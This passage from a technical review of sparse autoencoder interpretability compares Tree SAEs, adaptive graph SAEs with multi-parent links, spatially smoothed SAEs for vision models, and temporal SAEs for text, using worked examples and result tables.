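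On GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. Their splitting and absorption were similar to those of Matryoshka SAEs, which also use cumulative reconstruction but have no tree. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than both. The similar absorption scores suggest that cumulative reconstruction accounts for much of the improvement. The main drawback of Tree SAEs was that many latents were dead, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree.

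Gating guarantees perfect coverage in a Tree SAE, so perfect coverage is no evidence that the SAE has found a real hierarchy. The reconstruction condition is more informative. For parent-child pairs from 100 sampled parents, the researchers checked whether both decoder directions were among the five in the dictionary that best matched the classifier's direction. More pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in any other type of SAE, although some of the tree's own links failed.

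### Choosing whole sets of parents

A tree allows each latent only one parent, but a latent for the appellant in a lawsuit could reasonably belong under both appeals and parties to a case. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets each latent have any number of parents, including none. Its Adaptive Graph SAE (AG-SAE) starts from ordinary SAEs, then repeatedly builds a graph from scratch using the current dictionary, trains the dictionary to fit that graph, and repairs the dictionary where the graph suggests a fault.

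To build the graph, the method considers complete sets of parents for each child rather than one link at a time. A set P has to pass three tests for child c:

- **Coverage:** all the parents are active on a large enough share of the tokens on which c is active.
- **Representation:** the parents' combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's. The score is 1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖², where the sum runs over the parents and E averages over tokens on which c is active.
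- **Added contribution:** including c reduces the error that remains after reconstructing the activation from the parents alone. The reduction has to be a large enough share of the error with no latents at all.

The set's representation score must also exceed that of every proper subset (including the empty set) and every other candidate set of the same size by a fixed margin.

Suppose a child contributes (1, 1, 1) to an activation of (2, 2, 1), and its two parents contribute (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The pair of parents has a representation score of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, while either parent alone has a score of 0.33, so the pair is chosen. Rescaling the parents' contributions gives (2, 2, 0) at best, a squared error of 1. Adding the child removes this error. With no latents the squared error is 9, so the child's added contribution is 1/9, or 0.11.

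The method then accepts the sets that passed, starting with the highest representation score, and skips any that would create a loop.

The representation test fails when a child's direction is orthogonal to those of its parents. Subtracting the parents' contributions can then only increase the error, so the score cannot be above zero and the test selects no parents. Park and colleagues suggest an SAE encoding with orthogonal directions, in which one latent represents "animal" and another represents "mammal minus animal". The test would therefore reject a correct link in what may be the cleanest dictionary. It would accept the link only if the child's direction still contained part of the parent's. The reconstruction condition of Cao and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares both latents with the activations instead of with each other.

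### Training on the graph

The next part of the cycle adds a structural loss to the reconstruction error. Its terms are smooth versions of the tests. The loss is lower when parents are active with their child, when they predict what is missing after the child's contribution is removed, and when they predict it better than rival sets do. Another term prevents the child's direction from losing the part that its parents do not share.

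A step called absorption realignment then uses the links to correct misplaced content. It splits the child's direction into parts along its parents' directions and a remainder r:

d_c = Σ δ_p d_p + r, with every δ_p ≥ 0

The merged latent for "short" from the first section points along (0.71, 0.71), halfway between "starts with S" and "short". At strength 1.41, it contributes (1, 1). The split assigns (1, 0) to the parent latent, "starts with S", and leaves (0, 1) for the child, "short", without changing the reconstruction. During training, AG-SAE treats the child's direction as the sum of these two parts, so errors in the shared part also adjust the parent. Afterwards, it converts the sum back into a single direction.

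Realignment applies only to features that the graph links, and absorption can cause the graph to miss a link. If "starts with S" is never active on "short", its coverage is zero and the graph will not connect the two, but partial absorption leaves some coverage. AG-SAE also combines four dictionaries of different sizes on Gemma, and a general latent in a small dictionary may still be active where its counterpart in a large one is not.

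In the last repair, Shen and colleagues look for errors that keep pointing in the same direction when a child and its parents are active, and assign that direction to a new or existing latent. They then discard the old graph and test every latent's parents again. They repeat this cycle until both the graph and the latents have nearly stopped changing, or until the training budget runs out. In their main run, the share of latents whose parents changed between cycles fell from about 18% to 3%.

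### Exact recovery in an easy case

Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on synthetic data with 24 features, eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. AG-SAE found all 24 features and their correct parent sets. It also rejected all 32 false links and incomplete parent sets that the researchers had prepared as decoys, including links to grandparents and to merely correlated features. Tree SAE found 10 features and 8 correct parent sets, although it could not have represented the eight features with two parents.

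These data were easy. They had no noise, and the 24 features occupied 24 dimensions, so there was no superposition. On average, fewer than 1.4 features were active at a time. Related features also had correlated directions, which suits the representation test. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features too, so the experiment supports the way AG-SAE builds graphs more than the way it trains dictionaries.

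Recovery can fail in a harder setting. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time, and made some features depend on a parent. None of 200 ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the full set, and no latent met the criterion for merging a pair of features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training did not help in the setting where Plascencia tried it.

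The failure occurred even without parents or children, so hierarchy was not the cause. A graph built on such a dictionary would link latents that do not correspond to features. Testing AG-SAE on these data would show whether its cycle can recover from a poor starting dictionary.

### Results on Gemma

Shen and colleagues ran their main language-model test on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using a total of 30,720 latents, with about 50 active at a time in each dictionary. In the final graph, 65% of the latents had no links, 12% had only children, 18% had one parent and 5% had two or three. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that most latents stood alone when clustered by co-activation.

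The researchers checked samples of links in three ways on new text. Two checks tested whether the parents still predicted the child's contribution and whether the child still added something. For the third, a language model judged whether the latents' descriptions made sense as a broad concept and a narrower one, without knowing which method had produced them. HSAE in the table is a different system from the H-SAE above. It was introduced by Luo and colleagues in 2026 and learns a forest of latents.

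| Method | Absorption | Sensible single-parent links | Links passing all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 9.2% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 51.4% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka, graph added afterwards | 12.7% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

All the methods explained 66% to 68% of the variance. Tree SAE had the least absorption, but also fewer active latents (about 41), and few of its links made sense. Low absorption is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's links are right. Matryoshka and HSAE come close to AG-SAE's level of absorption, so most of the reduction from the ordinary SAE doesn't require AG-SAE's graph.

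The first two checks resemble the tests AG-SAE uses to select its links and the loss it trains on, so AG-SAE is partly built to score well on them. The language model's judgement is more independent. On that measure, AG-SAE beat the graph added to an ordinary SAE by 8 percentage points for single parents and by 17 for several parents (75.0% against 58.3%).

In an ablation with a fixed dictionary, choosing parents one at a time gave multi-parent links that passed the first two checks 31.7% of the time. Choosing complete sets of parents raised this to 64.3%, and then training the dictionary on the graph raised it to 69.6%. About 86% of the improvement therefore came from choosing parents in complete sets, which a researcher could do with any published SAE without retraining it.

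Training has clearer effects on the latents themselves. One round of realignment on a finished SAE lowered absorption from 42.1% to 28.1% with almost no change in reconstruction. Of 15,306 cases of absorption, 12,607 received a correction and 10,817 disappeared. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues removed the leading latent for each first letter. This lowered the model's score for the letter by 3.9 logits on average, compared with 3.2 for an ordinary SAE. When they continued training from the same checkpoint without the graph, the effects of such interventions did not grow.

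In one example from Gemma, a latent for appellants has three parents, which respond to appellate expressions, to the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to parties in litigation. All three parents are active on 91% of the tokens where the child is active, and the child is active on 99% of the tokens where all three parents are. The parents together therefore identify the child almost perfectly, but the child may then represent only their combination, like a latent for "red triangle" in a dictionary that already has "red" and "triangle". The child's added contribution is 6% of the error with no latents, which is a modest reason to keep it.

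### Directed links and symmetric penalties

AG-SAE's links are directed, unlike those of a graph Laplacian, and they also have a different origin. Suppose a Laplacian link of weight 1 connects "dog" and "labrador". A token about a poodle, with "dog" at strength 1 and "labrador" at 0, adds a penalty of 1, and so does the impossible case of a labrador that isn't a dog, with those strengths swapped. A directed link can allow the first case and discourage the second. The coverage term in AG-SAE's loss does this by applying only to tokens on which the child feature, here "labrador", is active. Tree SAE forbids the second case.

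Directed links also allow siblings (latents with the same parent) to be mutually exclusive, which a Laplacian would discourage. In Tree SAEs, siblings were active together less than 3% of the time.

### Smoothing over image patches

Symmetry is less of a problem when the links join inputs, because neither of two neighbouring image patches is more general than the other. Mencattini and colleagues use a Laplacian of this kind to stop SAEs from splitting an object among several latents. In an ordinary SAE for a vision model, the latent for grass may be inactive on some patches in the middle of a lawn, where other latents activate instead.

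Before imposing any structure, they checked that it existed, and found that a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than an equal number of random patches from the same image.

Smoothing every latent would blur edges and small objects, so their Spatial SAE splits the code into a smooth part S and an "innovation" part R, a term from signal processing for whatever the surroundings cannot predict. Each has one row per patch. With D as the dictionary and X as the activations, the loss is

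½‖X − (S + R)D‖² + λ_S‖S‖₁ + λ_R‖R‖₁ + (μ/2)[tr(SᵀLS) + tr(RᵀL̃R)]

where L̃ = κI − L and κ is the largest eigenvalue of L. For just two patches with a link of weight 1, κ is 2, and the spatial penalties on a single latent become (s₁ − s₂)² and (r₁ + r₂)². A latent that is active at strength 1 on both patches adds nothing in the smooth part and 4 in the innovation part. If it is active on only one patch, it adds 1 in either.

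Graphs with more links per patch separate the two parts more sharply. If each patch is linked to all patches within two steps on the grid, an interior patch has 12 neighbours. A latent active on that patch alone adds 12 in the smooth part and only about 4 in the innovation part.

The encoder has a matching structure. It predicts the smooth code of a patch from the neighbouring patches, without using the patch itself, and then encodes what the prediction missed. The two steps use separate parts of the dictionary.

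On synthetic images with known concepts, the Spatial SAE matched the true activity better than an ordinary SAE in all 300 comparisons for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% for ReLU. The data shared the prior's main features, though they were not generated from it. Some concepts covered smooth regions, and others appeared only on alternating patches, the kind of contrast that the innovation penalty favours.

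An ablation with TopK separated the effect of splitting the input from the effect of the graph penalty. The researchers gave one model the true smooth and innovation parts as separate inputs, with no graph penalty, and it beat the ordinary SAE on this measure in 98% of 159 settings. Adding a weak penalty improved the result further in 91% of them, but a strong penalty did so in only 79%. When the researchers varied the sparsity and the number of dimensions, the strong penalty made the match worse in a third of the settings.

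### The price in reconstruction

For real images, Mencattini and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision model, and photographs in which people had labelled every region. For each class, they took the latent that detected it best and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier. With 16 active latents, this normalised F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% for TopK. The codes also matched the labelled regions more closely, and a language model that was not told which SAE had produced each map rated the Spatial SAE's latents higher.

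However, the explained variance fell from 70.4% to 52.4%. The researchers argue that this loss is acceptable because it is concentrated in fine detail, where concepts vary little. As with SASA, a comparison at similar explained variance is fairer, and their results for different numbers of active latents allow one. The table gives normalised F1, with explained variance in brackets.

| SAE type | Ordinary | Spatial, equally many active latents | Spatial, similar explained variance |
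|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5% (70.4%) | 65.4% (52.4%) | 57.3% (69.1%) |
| BatchTopK | 55.9% (69.2%) | 60.3% (52.4%) | 55.0% (68.4%) |
| ReLU | 49.1% (66.1%) | 52.3% (51.1%) | 44.8% (66.1%) |
| JumpReLU | 49.8% (67.5%) | 54.3% (51.6%) | 52.2% (67.4%) |

At similar explained variance, the Spatial SAE's advantage disappears for TopK and BatchTopK, reverses for ReLU, and shrinks to a small gain for JumpReLU. The Spatial SAE also needs 4 to 16 times as many active latents to reach that explained variance. The prior therefore helps someone who wants a code with few active latents that follows regions and who can accept poor reconstruction.

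The gain also depends on the choice of measure, because labelled regions are smooth and any method that fills holes should match them better. Averaging an ordinary SAE's codes over neighbouring patches after training would be a simple baseline for testing how much of the gain depends on learning a different dictionary.

### Linking successive tokens

In text, the natural neighbours are successive tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the dictionary into high-level latents, meant for topics and meaning, and low-level latents, meant for individual words and grammar. A contrastive loss on only the high-level latents makes their codes similar for adjacent tokens and dissimilar for tokens from different texts.

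A smoothness penalty alone would be lowest if the high-level latents never changed. Pushing the high-level latents of different texts apart rules out this solution, because a constant code could not distinguish the texts. The low-level latents encode whatever the high-level ones leave unexplained. In a variant, the loss compares each token with a randomly chosen earlier one, which encourages consistency over longer distances.

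The paper reports that the high-level latents pick up meaning and context. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the same design to study models trained to reason, because a line of reasoning spans many tokens.

Lubana and colleagues drop the requirement that neighbouring codes be similar. Their Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from the preceding context and a residual containing the new information. This suits language better than smoothing does, because text can change in predictable ways. After "Monday, Tuesday", the next day is easy to predict, but its code should differ from the code for Tuesday. A Laplacian over tokens would penalise that difference even though it can be predicted from the context.

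The method detected boundaries between events in stories and separated slowly changing information from fast-changing information. It also correctly parsed garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is the verb. Ordinary SAEs did markedly worse on all these tasks.

The split into a predictable part and a remainder is close to the Spatial SAE's. The main difference is that a token's context contains only earlier tokens, while an image patch has neighbours on every side.

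### Where the links come from

A graph based on position takes no work to obtain, and training cannot change it to fit the dictionary. But it can link positions whose content doesn't belong together. Two adjacent patches may lie on opposite sides of the edge of a roof, and two adjacent tokens may belong to different sentences. The innovation part and the low-level latents are meant to handle such exceptions.

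Links can also come from an outside model, such as the text embedder used to build the GPT-2 crosscoder's graph. This allows links between distant inputs, but the links depend on what the embedder represents. If the trained codes then resemble the graph, they may reflect which inputs the embedder represents as similar, rather than which ones GPT-2 does.

Learned links can follow the language model most closely, but they are also the easiest to mistake for structure discovered in the model. Tree SAE's gating produces perfect coverage between any two latents it links. AG-SAE trains its latents to pass the tests that selected their links, so an accidental link can become a real dependence in the next dictionary. Rebuilding the graph from scratch does not fully protect against this, because the dictionary has already adapted to the old graph. Shen and colleagues build and evaluate the graph on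 separate data, which guards against chance patterns in one sample of text but not against dependences that training has created.

A result is stronger evidence when it was not built into training. The labels that a language model gave to AG-SAE's latents were not used to build the graph, and Lubana and colleagues did not give their method the points where events in a story begin. High-level latents that change slowly are weaker evidence, because the contrastive loss trains them to do so.

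Training with deliberately wrong links would be a more direct test. For images, a researcher could shuffle the patch positions before building the graph and see how much of the improvement remains. For AG-SAE, one could replace the parents with random latents that are active equally often, train on that graph, and count how many false links remain when the method rebuilds the graph.
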